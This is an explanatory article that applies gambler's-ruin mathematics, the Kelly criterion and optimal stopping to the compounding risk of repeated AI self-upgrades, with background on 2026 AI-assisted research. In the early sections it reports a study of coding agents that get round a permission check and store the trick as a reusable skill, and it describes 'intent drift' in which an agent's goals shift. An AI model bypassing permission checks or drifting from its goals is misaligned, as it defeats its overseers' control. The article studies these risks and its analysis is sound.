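# Kelly betting, risk of ruin and compounding danger in repeated AI self-upgrades

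## What does it mean to treat an AI's self-upgrades as a series of bets?

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) is the process by which an AI system changes itself to become more capable, or helps to build a more capable successor. A system that can do this once can usually do it again, and each round may carry some chance of an irreversible loss. Gamblers face a similar problem, because a player who has a small advantage and keeps betting can still go broke. Mathematicians have studied the probability of this, called the "risk of ruin", since the seventeenth century. The Kelly criterion, which the physicist John L. Kelly published in 1956, is a rule for how much of their money such a player should stake each time. The same mathematics bears on whether an AI should accept a long series of upgrades that each look favourable, and on whether the danger builds up along the way.

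Researchers call this repeated self-upgrading recursive self-improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer describes it as an AI system creating a better one, which then creates a better one still. He traces the idea to I. J. Good, who in 1965 expected it to lead to an "intelligence explosion."

Each step of the process is a self-upgrade, a lasting change that an AI makes to itself or its successor, meant to raise its abilities. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same trick for getting round a permission check. One uses the trick once, keeps no record of it and is unchanged afterwards. The other stores the trick as a reusable skill, gets a high score for it and uses it again. That agent has changed, and a model that developers later train on its work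 may inherit the habit. In each round of improvement, as the paper describes it, an updater proposes candidate changes, an evaluator guides the choice among them, and the system commits the chosen change to its lasting state, from which the next round starts. In betting terms, the system places its bet when it commits the change, which is not guaranteed to be an improvement.

By late 2026 AI systems did a good deal of the work of building their successors, while people kept the decisions. In September OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still decided "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". In its next report, of 18 November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded unaided on 46% of tasks that take a person two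 to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers hand over. For the model GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers on pretraining (the first, large-scale stage of training) credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described working out some ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, Codex. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported in September. The companies reported all of these numbers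 themselves. The one outside check is by the nonprofit evaluator METR, which examined Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that benchmark progress had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it called that estimate uncertain. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

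So in 2026 the bettor was still a company, heavily assisted by its AI. Conitzer took part in a working group on recursive self-improvement in October 2026 and reports that its members first had to settle whether the term covers a process in which people still do some of the steps, or one in which they only supply hardware and approve what the AI proposes. He adds that approval may mean little once people no longer understand what they are approving. The betting model avoids this question by assuming a single agent that decides on its own upgrades. The chance of survival is calculated the same way whoever decides, but ruin for the AI and ruin for people can be quite different events.

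### Stake, prize and ruin

An AI that overwrites its own parameters stakes everything it has, including the machinery it uses to evaluate bets, whereas a gambler can keep some chips back. Its stake is all that it could still achieve as it is now. Whether an AI could hold part of itself back matters for applying the Kelly criterion. The prize is greater ability. Ability is useful to an agent mainly for what it brings, so the natural unit for both stake and prize is whatever the agent values, such as problems solved over its whole future. If that amount is 1 before any upgrade, an upgrade that makes the agent 10% better at getting what it values raises it to 1.1.

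Ruin can take several forms. A faulty update can leave the system unable to run or too damaged to repair itself. The people in charge can find the new version unacceptable and withdraw it permanently. The agent can also lose its goals, so that its successor works very well but pursues something else. Gong and colleagues call the gradual version of this "intent drift" and give the example of a research agent that comes to put publishable findings ahead of independent replication. Such a successor, however capable, may be worth nothing or less than nothing to a predecessor that wanted true results. Gong and colleagues note that existing studies show targeted training can shift a model's behaviour broadly, but that this does not by itself establish drift over a series of updates.

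Loss of goals, unlike the other forms of ruin, is easy to miss. It is obvious when a system stops running, but a constraint can weaken while performance improves. Gong and colleagues mention a fine-tuned model (one given further training for a particular purpose) that becomes more capable but less reliable at refusing harmful requests. In that case, the upgrade that lost the bet also raises the benchmark score. Some effects may emerge only in later versions, so an agent could make several more bets without knowing that it was already ruined.

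All of these cases are irreversible. Probability theorists call a state absorbing if a process that enters it never leaves. Bankruptcy is absorbing for a gambler who cannot borrow. A broken update is only a setback, however expensive, if an engineer can reinstall the previous version. Below, "ruin" always means an absorbing state from which no further gain is possible. The total probability of having been ruined can therefore never fall as upgrades go on, but it can level off if the risk per upgrade (the probability that one upgrade leads to ruin, given that all earlier ones did not) shrinks fast enough.

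### Expected value and utility

The running example is an upgrade with a 99% chance of multiplying what the agent values by 1.1 and a 1% chance of permanently ruining the agent. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of any real system.

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For one upgrade that gives

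$$0.99 \times 1.1 + 0.01 \times 0 = 1.089,$$

against 1 for an agent that stays as it is. A gamble is fair when its expected value equals the stake and favourable when it is higher, so this one is favourable by 8.9%.

Expected value alone does not settle what an agent should choose, because the agent may not regard twice as much as twice as good. A utility function represents an agent's preferences by giving each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Suppose a riskier upgrade triples what the agent values with probability one half and ruins the agent otherwise. An agent with linear utility, meaning utility proportional to the amount, compares 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 with the 1 it gets by declining, and accepts. An agent whose utility is the square root of the amount compares 0.5 × 1.73 = 0.87 with 1 and declines. Both calculate correctly, but they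 have different preferences. Writers on betting often use the term more narrowly, although the logarithm is only one of many utility functions. Miller (2025), in *The Kelly Criterion and Utility Function Optimisation for Stochastic Binary Games*, for instance, reserves "utility function" for the expected logarithm of wealth, an idea he credits to Bernoulli in the eighteenth century.

### The gambler's ruin

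The classical problem concerns a gambler who starts with $i$ units of money and stakes one unit per round. Each round brings one unit with probability $p$ and costs one with probability $q = 1 - p$. The gambler stops on reaching a target of $N$ units, or at zero, which is absorbing. Write $R_i$ for the probability of ending at zero. After one round the gambler holds either $i+1$ or $i-1$ units and faces the same problem again, so

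$$R_i = p\,R_{i+1} + q\,R_{i-1}, \qquad R_0 = 1, \quad R_N = 0.$$

In a fair game ($p = q = \tfrac12$) the solution is a straight line, and in any other game it involves powers of $q/p$:

$$R_i = 1 - \frac{i}{N} \ \text{ (fair)}, \qquad R_i = \frac{(q/p)^i - (q/p)^N}{1 - (q/p)^N} \ \text{ (otherwise)}.$$

A gambler who plans to play forever has no target, so we let $N$ grow without limit. The probability of ruin is then 1 in a fair game, whatever the starting sum. In a favourable game, where $p$ is above one half, it is $(q/p)^i$, which is less than 1.

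Suppose a gambler stakes one unit at a time and wins each bet with probability $p = 0.52$. A gambler who starts with 10 units and plays for ever goes broke with probability $(0.48/0.52)^{10}$, about 45%. One who starts with 50 units has the same advantage but goes broke with probability 1.8%, because they can absorb more losses in excess of wins. Gamblers who survive the early rounds tend to accumulate money while still staking one unit at a time, so their risk of ruin falls, and the probability of ruin over an endless series stays well below 100%.

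That protection disappears if the gambler stakes everything each time. In Miller's example of a coin that pays even money, the holdings double with every win and the first loss takes all of them, so the probability of ruin within $N$ rounds is $1 - p^N$, which tends to 1 as $N$ grows. With $p = 0.52$, each round has an expected value of 1.04 for every unit staked, but the chance of lasting ten rounds is about 0.14%.

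### The running example over many upgrades

An AI that stakes its whole self on each upgrade is like Miller's all-in gambler, but with much better odds and a smaller prize. Its survival probability, the probability that none of its first $n$ upgrades leads to ruin, is $0.99^n$. If it survives them all, it holds $1.1^n$ times what it started with.

| Upgrades | Survival probability | What a surviving agent holds (start = 1) |
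|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.6 |
| 69 | 50% | 718 |
| 100 | 37% | 13,781 |
| 500 | 0.7% | about 5 × 10²⁰ |

A 1% risk of ruin is small for one upgrade, but an agent that takes it 69 times is slightly more likely than not to be ruined. After 500 upgrades, roughly one agent in 150 is left, with enormous holdings.

These figures depend on four assumptions. One is that the risk stays at 1% for every upgrade. The real risk might fall as an agent learns to check its work, or rise as the changes become harder to understand.

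The model also assumes that the upgrades are independent, so surviving ninety-nine of them gives the agent no information about the hundredth. Conitzer shows why this assumption matters by considering two developers who might each start recursive self-improvement. If their risks add up, two attempts do twice the expected damage of one. But if such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which, the second attempt adds no danger to the first. He compares this to two tenants with candles in a house that may or may not be extremely flammable. If it is, one candle is enough to burn it down. He thinks the truth probably lies somewhere in between. His developers act side by side, but the same point applies to successive upgrades. If there is a 1% chance that upgrades of a certain kind are always fatal and a 99% chance that they never are, the first upgrade carries the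 same 1% risk as before, but the probability of surviving 500 is still 99%. How closely real upgrades resemble either case depends on the AI systems and can't be worked out from the arithmetic alone.

Ruin in the model is also total, leaving the agent with exactly zero. In an actual failure, the agent might instead lose half of its abilities, or be replaced by a successor that still cares a little about the old goals.

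Finally, the gains multiply, because each upgrade adds 10% of whatever the agent has by then. The prize therefore grows in proportion to the stake, and the hundredth upgrade is as favourable as the first. If each upgrade instead added a fixed 0.1, one tenth of the starting amount, the prize would stay the same while the stake grew, and even an agent with linear utility would eventually have too much to lose. Another upgrade would raise its expected value only while it held less than 9.9. It would have a 41% chance of surviving the 89 upgrades needed to reach that level.

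## Why would an agent with linear utility accept near-certain ruin?

An agent with linear utility ranks its options by expected value alone. In the running example, each upgrade multiplies that value by 1.089, however much the agent already holds. If it accepts $n$ upgrades in a row, its expected value is

$$0.99^n \times 1.1^n = 1.089^n.$$

Expected value rises with every upgrade, so an agent with linear utility never has a reason to refuse one. After 500 upgrades, its expected value is about 3 × 10¹⁸ times its starting value, but its probability of survival is 0.7%.

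It is tempting to blame shortsightedness, as if the agent looked only one upgrade ahead and would stop if it thought the whole series through. But careful planning leads to the same choices. Suppose the agent knows how many upgrades remain and works backwards from the last one. With one left, it can keep its holdings $x$ or accept and get $1.089x$ on average, so it will accept. With two left, it knows that it will accept the final one in any case. Refusing the present upgrade is therefore worth $1.089x$, and accepting it is worth $0.99 \times 1.089 \times 1.1x = 1.089^2x$. The same step works for any number $k$ of remaining upgrades, and the value of holding $x$ with $k$ to go is

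$$V_k(x) = 1.089^k\,x.$$

So accepting everything is the best policy of all those available to this agent, and the amount at stake has no influence on the choice. An agent that holds 10²⁰ is exactly as willing to risk it as an agent that holds 1. (An agent that could stake only part of itself, as Kelly's rule recommends for gamblers, would have a further option, but here the choice is all or nothing.)

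The 1% risk is also well below the most the agent would accept. If an upgrade brings a proportional gain $g$ and carries a risk of ruin $r$, a linear agent accepts whenever $(1-r)(1+g) > 1$, or equivalently when $r < g/(1+g)$. For a 10% gain, the limit is about 9.1%. The agent would therefore accept a 9% risk, even though each such upgrade raises expected value by only 0.1%. Fifty of these upgrades raise expected value by about 5% and leave the agent a 0.9% chance of survival.

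### Where the average comes from

If a thousand agents each make 500 upgrades at the original 1% risk, about 993 of them end with nothing. The other seven or so hold about 5 × 10²⁰ each, which makes the average across all thousand about 3 × 10¹⁸. No agent ends up near that average. All of the expected value comes from the 0.7% of cases in which the agent survives.

The median agent does much worse than the mean well before 500 upgrades. After 69 upgrades, the expected value is 359 times the starting amount, but slightly more than half of the agents have nothing. The term "expected value" is misleading here, because nobody who understood the gamble would expect to receive that amount.

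An agent with linear utility can know that ruin is nearly certain and still accept the gamble. It prefers a 0.7% chance of 5 × 10²⁰ to a guaranteed 10¹⁸ because the gamble has a higher expected value, 3.5 × 10¹⁸. Having linear utility means ranking options this way. Someone who finds the choice mad can argue that no sensible agent has such a utility function, but can't show that the agent has made a mistake in pursuing it.

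### Doubling the Earth

At least one person has publicly defended this attitude. In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. In the transcript, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), Cowen asked whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham, for whom the right act is the one that produces the most total happiness, should be risk-neutral (that is, have linear utility) about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

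Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing. Bankman-Fried accepted "with one caveat", that the two Earths must not interact. If they shared a universe, he said, people from the first might eventually have colonised the second anyway, in which case adding a second Earth would not really double the value.

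The caveat matters because even a small discount for overlap would make the game a bad bet for a linear agent. At these odds, the total prize must be worth more than 1/0.51, or about 1.96 times the stake, so the new Earth must be worth more than about 96% of the old one.

Cowen told Bankman-Fried to set such doubts aside, and he agreed to take the pure hypothetical. One round then has an expected value of 1.02 Earths. Ten rounds have an expected value of 1.22 Earths, with a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths and a 99.88% chance of none. Cowen asked about the chance that anything would be left, and whether he had just "St. Petersburg paradoxed" Bankman-Fried into nonexistence. (In the St. Petersburg game, the prize doubles with each coin toss until the coin lands tails, so the expected prize is infinite, although most players win very little.) Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with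 "an enormously valuable existence".

That reply is correct for any fixed number of rounds, since there is always some chance of winning the enormous prize. It fails if the player never stops playing, because the probability that anything remains then falls to zero. Later in the interview, when Cowen asked about the limits of his utilitarianism, Bankman-Fried said that the reasoning became hard when it involved infinity, and that the mathematics works nicely as long as the numbers are finite. He was talking about infinite happiness, though, and did not connect the point with the game.

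Bankman-Fried's willingness to gamble came up again when Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him for fraud. According to a court reporter's account that Cowen relayed in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), the judge described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". The fraud was separate from this attitude to risk, because, as the judge also said, the customers' funds were not his to use. A risk-neutral utilitarian can lose their own money on such gambles without defrauding anybody.

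### An endless series has no best stopping point

Suppose now that the upgrades never run out and the agent can stop after any number of them. Stopping after $n$ upgrades has an expected value of $1.089^n$, so stopping one upgrade later is always better. But an agent that never stops ends with nothing, with probability one, because its chance of surviving $n$ upgrades, $0.99^n$, shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Never stopping is therefore worse than stopping at any fixed point, so there is no best policy.

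Mathematicians study such choices under the name of optimal stopping. Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines a stopping problem by a sequence of random events, whose probabilities the player knows, and a reward for stopping at each point, including a reward for never stopping at all. Ferguson also assumes that the possible rewards stay below some random quantity with a finite average. The running example violates this assumption. Think of a lucky agent that always stops just before the upgrade that would have ruined it. It survives exactly $k$ upgrades with probability $0.01 \times 0.99^k$ and then holds $1.1^k$, so on average it gets

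$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 0.01 \times 0.99^k \times 1.1^k = 0.01 \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 1.089^k = \infty.$$

The expected payoff from stopping at the best moment, chosen with perfect hindsight, is not finite here, so the usual theorems guaranteeing that the agent has an optimal time to stop do not apply.

A player might fall back on looking one step ahead, continuing only if going one more round and then stopping is worth more on average than stopping now. In *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a later chapter of the book, Ferguson proves that this rule is optimal for a limited number of rounds, provided that once it calls for stopping, it would also do so in every later round. This covers an agent offered 500 upgrades, for whom the rule never calls for stopping and taking all 500 is optimal. With no limit on the number of rounds, Ferguson notes, the same rule can be the worst of all because it "has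 you continue forever and receive nothing". The usual way to solve an endless problem is to solve longer and longer limited versions and see what their solutions approach. In the running example, the solution to every limited version is to accept all the upgrades, so the solutions approach never stopping, which is worth zero.

### Committing in advance

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne collected puzzles of this kind in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003; revised version in *Mind*, 2004). In one of them, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven for one day in Hell. He accepts, and after each day in Hell, before he has spent any of his days in Heaven, God repeats the offer. He always accepts, so he spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues point out that he makes a plain error by judging each offer without asking which later offers he will accept.

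In the next example, the agent doesn't make this error. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes finitely many, nothing bad happens, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden. Satan argues that she should take the first piece whatever she does with the others. If she takes finitely many of the others, the first piece gives her more apple without harm. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave anyway and may as well have it. The same argument applies to every other piece. Eve, who has considered all her future choices, takes every piece and has to leave the Garden.

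Nearly the same argument applies to the self-upgrading agent. If the agent will accept some finite number of later upgrades, accepting the present one multiplies its expected value by 1.089. If it will accept infinitely many, it ends with zero whatever it does now. So accepting is never worse than declining, and an agent that reasons this way at every step ruins itself.

Arntzenius and colleagues give different verdicts depending on how Eve chooses. If she makes one decision about all the pieces, Satan's inference fails. When there are infinitely many pieces, choosing the better option for each one does not guarantee that the combination is rational. She should choose some large finite number, although no number is best. If she decides piece by piece, the outcome depends on whether she can bind herself, meaning irrevocably commit to a plan such as taking a million pieces and no more. Intending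 to stop is not enough, because after the millionth piece she will have a good reason to take another. If she cannot bind herself and is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, they conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. In their view, she suffers because she cannot bind herself, but she has done nothing irrational.

The commitment also has to be almost perfect. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the observation that tiny, independent chances of weakening are fatal in an endless series. Suppose an agent resolves to stop after 500 upgrades but has a one-in-ten-million chance of relapsing at each later opportunity. With probability one, it will relapse infinitely often and eventually be ruined.

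Christopher Meacham, in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), disputes the claim that such disasters do not count against decision theory. In his version of Eve's case, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10, so she ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused everything, and she can foresee this from the start. The defence relies on what he calls the Binding Principle, which says that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Taken literally, the principle would excuse a theory that told such agents to *minimise* their expected utility, so Meacham adds a restriction to exclude such theories. He still thinks we should reject it. It resembles an earlier defence that appealed to mixed acts, in which the agent leaves its choice to a chance device, and he finds both problematic for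 similar reasons. Accepting the principle would also affect other disputes, such as whether it counts against a theory that the people who follow it predictably end up poorer than those who don't.

This debate depends largely on what binding means. Meacham distinguishes an agent with extra options, each of which takes it straight to the outcome of a plan, from an agent with enough willpower to stick to its plans. Willpower doesn't help Eve if she follows standard decision theory at every step, because sticking to the plan would violate the theory at the million-and-first piece. An AI that can rewrite itself might have the extra options, for example if it could permanently delete the machinery it uses to make upgrades. But a successor with the same linear utility would want to rebuild the machinery if it could.

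Even with a perfect commitment to stop, the linear agent would still face near-certain ruin, because it values a plan to stop after 500 upgrades, with a 0.7% chance of survival, more than a plan to stop after ten, with a 90% chance. Meacham suggests that where no option is best, decision theory could permit any option whose expected utility reaches some very large threshold. The risk then depends on the threshold. An agent that requires a tenfold gain in expected value can stop after 28 upgrades, with a 75% chance of survival, while one that requires a millionfold gain needs 163 upgrades and has a 19% chance. Arntzenius and colleagues concede that any such threshold is arbitrary for someone whose utility rises without limit. They also decline to resolve the puzzles by banning unbounded utility functions, which they regard as a last resort, though an agent whose utility levels off towards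 a ceiling would eventually stop.

An agent with linear utility accepts near-certain ruin even when the number of upgrades is finite. With a limit of 500 upgrades, the policy that maximizes its expected utility ruins it 99.3% of the time. An endless series adds a paradox, because no policy is best.

### When each success adds a fixed amount

The agent accepts near-certain ruin because its utility is linear and its gains multiply. If the gains added up instead, the same agent would stop upgrading on its own.

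The standard example is the burglar problem, which Ferguson sets as an exercise and credits to Haggstrom (1966). A burglar keeps his loot until he is caught, at which point he loses everything, including his starting fortune, and has to retire. The chance of getting caught is the same for each burglary, and he wants to retire with the largest expected fortune. Ferguson's *Solutions to the Exercises of Chapter 1* writes the payoff as the whole accumulated sum multiplied by a factor that drops permanently to zero at the first arrest, and sets the payoff of never retiring at zero. As in the running example, ruin is total and utility is linear.

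Let each successful burglary bring an amount $a$, and let $p$ be the probability of getting away with it. A burglar who holds $y$ gains on average from one more job if

$$p\,(y + a) > y, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad y < \frac{p}{1-p}\,a.$$

With $p = 0.99$ the limit is 99 times the usual haul, so a burglar who starts from zero retires after 99 successes. He is then indifferent about attempting a hundredth burglary, since 0.99 × 100 = 99. His chance of getting that far is $0.99^{99}$, about 37%. The agent in the earlier variant, which started with 1 and gained 0.1 per upgrade, begins with the equivalent of ten hauls, so it stops after 89 upgrades.

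Looking one step ahead is reliable here because once the burglar's fortune reaches the limit, it can't drop below it unless he is caught. So if stopping is right now, it will be right in every later round. The hindsight test also gives a finite answer, since a burglar who always retired just before the fatal job would take home 99 hauls on average. The best rule without hindsight averages 36.6.

In the burglar's inequality, the fortune $y$ appears on both sides but the haul $a$ on only one, so the inequality fails once $y$ is large enough. When gains multiply instead, the condition is $0.99 \times 1.1y > y$, where $y$ cancels, so the condition holds however large the fortune is.

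If each upgrade carries a 1% risk of ruin, an agent with linear utility accepts another one as long as it would increase its holdings by more than 1/99, or about 1.01%. It will eventually stop if the proportional gains shrink below that level, and the faster they shrink, the sooner it stops. If its holdings grow as the square of the number of successful upgrades, it stops after 199 and has a 13.5% chance of surviving that long. If they grow as the tenth power, it stops after 995 and has a 0.005% chance. Showing that the gains from self-upgrades must eventually slow down is therefore not enough to rule out near-certain ruin, because the agent may accept hundreds of upgrades before the gains are small enough for it to stop.

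### An agent near the edge of a catastrophe

The burglar weighs only what he already has. You might expect a forward-looking agent to be more careful, because ruin also takes away everything it could have gained later. Yujiao Chen tested a version of this idea in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026). In Chen's model, an agent is some whole number of steps from a catastrophic state that it can never leave. Each round, it chooses between a safe action, which moves it by a known amount, and a risky one, which moves it away from the catastrophe with some probability and toward it otherwise. Its reward is the distance it gains or loses. Its utility is linear, and it values a reward slightly less for each round of delay. Chen computed the best policy for 495 combinations of the model's parameters.

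In one setting where conditions are good, the safe action gains 1. The risky action gains 24 with probability 65% and loses 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The best policy is to take the safe action in the 30 positions nearest the catastrophe, where a single loss would be fatal, and to gamble only beyond them. An agent that considered only the next round would always gamble.

When conditions are bad, the agent does the reverse. In Chen's example, the safe action loses 16, while the gamble loses 18 on average, with a 40% chance of gaining 30 and a 60% chance of losing 50. The agent can't avoid catastrophe in the long run. Far from the edge, it usually takes the safe action, which loses less on average. In the 16 positions nearest to the catastrophe, it gambles, because the safe action would take it over the edge and winning the gamble would delay that. In all 69 declining settings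 that Chen tried, the agent gambled in the positions closest to ruin. A self-upgrading AI that expected its developers to replace it soon whatever it did would be in a similar position, and might accept an upgrade that it would refuse if its prospects were good.

Psychologists have measured similar attitudes to risk in people, who tend to be cautious about gains and to gamble when facing losses. Chen claims only that an agent with no special dislike of losses can act this way because of its situation, and does not claim to have explained human behaviour. A program that was not given the probabilities learned much the same behaviour by trial and error. However, the model is simple, with one dimension, two actions and a single catastrophe.

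The agent in the running example counts lost future gains, as Chen's agent does, but counting them doesn't make it careful. Suppose it holds 1 and is considering an upgrade, with another 499 to come. If it declines this one and accepts the rest, its expected value is about 3 × 10¹⁸. Accepting this one adds a 1% risk of losing all of that, an expected loss of about 3 × 10¹⁶. But a successful upgrade also adds 10% to everything that follows, and a 99% chance of that is worth about 3 × 10¹⁷, roughly ten times the expected loss. Future upgrades multiply the loss from ruin and the gain from success by the same factor, so the agent makes the same decision as it would if this were the last upgrade.

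In Chen's model, a win does not make later wins bigger. In the good setting, where a reward one round later counts for 95% as much, the whole future is worth at most 5.1/(1 − 0.95) = 102 to an agent far from the edge. A win of 24 can't raise that limit, but a fatal loss wipes out the future, so near the edge the future is mostly a reason for caution. Discounting alone does not explain why this agent differs from the one in the running example. If the agent in the running example also valued everything 5% less for each upgrade it had to wait, every upgrade would still multiply its expected value by 0.95 × 1.089, or about 1.03.

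Chen's agent can also reduce the danger, because each safe step takes it further from the edge, and beyond 30 units a single loss can no longer ruin it. In the running example, refusing an upgrade leaves the next one just as dangerous, so waiting achieves nothing. A linear agent would wait if waiting helped. Suppose it could skip one upgrade and use the time to cut the risk of every later one from 1% to 0.1%. Skipping would divide its expected value by 1.089, but each later upgrade would then multiply it by 1.0989 instead of 1.089. Skipping therefore gives a higher expected value if ten or more later upgrades remain.

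## What does the Kelly criterion say, and can an AI stake only part of itself?

So far the agent has had to stake everything on an upgrade or refuse it. The Kelly criterion is for players who can stake less, and it grew out of communication theory. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) wanted to explain what the transmission rate of a noisy channel means when nobody encodes the signal. He imagined a gambler whose private wire carries baseball results before the public hears them. If the wire is always right, staking everything doubles the gambler's money on each game. If it is sometimes wrong, a gambler who keeps staking everything is sure to go broke.

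### Deriving the Kelly fraction

Take a gambler who wins an even-money bet with probability $p$, loses it with probability $q = 1-p$, and stakes the same fraction $f$ of their current money every round. A win multiplies the money by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. After $N$ rounds, with $W$ wins and $L$ losses, a starting sum $V_0$ has become

$$V_N = V_0\,(1+f)^W (1-f)^L.$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by $N$ gives the growth per round:

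$$\frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{V_N}{V_0} = \frac{W}{N}\ln(1+f) + \frac{L}{N}\ln(1-f).$$

Over a long series the share of wins, $W/N$, approaches $p$, and the share of losses approaches $q$. The growth per round therefore approaches a fixed number, the long-run growth rate:

$$g(f) = p\ln(1+f) + q\ln(1-f).$$

This curve starts at zero when $f = 0$, rises, and then falls without limit as $f$ approaches 1. It peaks where its slope is zero, that is, where $p/(1+f) = q/(1-f)$, which gives the Kelly fraction

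$$f^* = p - q.$$

A gambler who wins 60% of the time should therefore stake 20% of their money each round. The money then grows by about 2% a round and doubles roughly every 34 rounds. In Kelly's story, this gambler's wire is wrong 40% of the time, and the best growth rate, 0.029 doublings per round, equals the number of bits the wire transmits per round.

The table shows what happens over 100 rounds to gamblers who have the same 60% chance of winning but stake different fractions.

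| Share staked | Growth rate per round | Median holdings (start = 1) | Mean holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 2.0% | 7.5 | 50.5 |
| 30% | 1.5% | 4.4 | 339 |
| 40% | −0.2% | 0.78 | 2,200 |
| 100% | minus infinity | 0 | 83 million |

Mean wealth rises with the stake up to 100%, while median wealth peaks at the Kelly fraction. At a stake of 40%, the median gambler ends up with less than they started with, even though every bet is favorable. Five typical rounds bring three wins and two losses, which turn 1 into 1.4³ × 0.6² = 0.99. A gambler who stakes 20% gets 1.2³ × 0.8² = 1.11 from the same results. Staking everything gives a growth rate of minus infinity, because the first loss leaves nothing and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

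With these odds, growth falls to zero at a stake of about 39%. Edward Thorp, the mathematician who worked out card counting in blackjack, explains in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006) that if a gambler always stakes less than this break-even fraction, their money will eventually exceed any given amount, and if they always stake more, it will shrink towards zero. Both outcomes have probability one. The shrinking gambler never holds exactly nothing, since they always keep a fraction back, but it is reasonable to call this ruin.

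Kelly claimed that a gambler who uses his fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who uses any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. He used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it, and he made no claim that money has logarithmic value. If the gambler could bet only one dollar a week and couldn't reinvest his winnings, Kelly wrote, he should maximize his expected value. Kelly also acknowledged that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the best stake would depend on how the gambler compared being broke with owning a fortune. Economists disagree about whether a rational agent has to care about long-run growth.

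### Staking less than the Kelly fraction

Full Kelly betting is a rough ride. Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024), in *Long-term capital growth*, name the size of the stakes as its main disadvantage, and trace it to the fact that the logarithm is less averse to risk than other commonly used utility functions. Many gamblers and investors therefore stake a fixed proportion $c$ of the Kelly fraction, a practice called fractional Kelly. Thorp gives the probability that such a bettor's money ever falls to a share $x$ of the starting amount:

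$$P(\text{ever falling to } x) = x^{\,2/c \,-\, 1}.$$

At full Kelly ($c = 1$) the exponent is 1, so the chance of ever losing half the starting money is 1/2. At half Kelly ($c = 1/2$) the exponent is 3, and the chance falls to 1/8. The growth rate, as a share of the maximum, is $c(2-c)$, so the half-Kelly bettor keeps three quarters of the growth. Thorp reports that most of the blackjack players and teams he knew of strongly preferred this tradeoff. At twice the Kelly fraction ($c = 2$), the exponent and the growth rate are both zero, so the bettor is certain at some point to lose any given share of the starting money short of all of it. The gambler above who stakes 40% is roughly in this position.

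Both formulas assume the bettor's money changes smoothly, which is a good approximation when each bet changes it only slightly. They also give little indication of how long the bettor's advantage takes to show. Thorp considers a coin that wins 51% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 2% of the bettor's money. After 10,000 tosses, a full-Kelly bettor has a 16% chance of being no better off than at the start. That chance is 7% at half Kelly and 31% at one and a half times Kelly.

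Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, propose choosing the stake that maximizes the growth rate minus a penalty for variance. For a coin that wins 75% of the time, the Kelly stake is 50%. With the penalty set equal to the variance, the best stake is about 20%, which lowers the growth rate from 0.13 to 0.08 and the variance of the growth per round from about 0.22 to 0.03. The bettor chooses the size of the penalty, and every stake below Kelly's is best for some size, so the method makes the trade-off between growth and variance explicit but does not determine how much to stake.

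### The running example with a reserve

A successful self-upgrade in the running example adds 10%, not 100%, so the formula needs to allow for uneven odds. If a win brings $b$ for each unit staked, the growth rate is

$$g(f) = p\ln(1+bf) + q\ln(1-f).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $pb(1-f) = q(1+bf)$, and therefore

$$f^* = \frac{bp - q}{b} = p - \frac{q}{b}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, $q = 0.01$ and $b = 0.1$, the Kelly fraction is 0.99 − 0.1 = 89%. Suppose the agent can keep 11% of what it values out of each upgrade. A success then multiplies its total by 1.089, a failure leaves it with 11%, and its long-run growth rate is 6.2% per upgrade. After 100 upgrades, the median agent has failed once and holds about 510 times its starting total, while the median agent that stakes everything each time has nothing.

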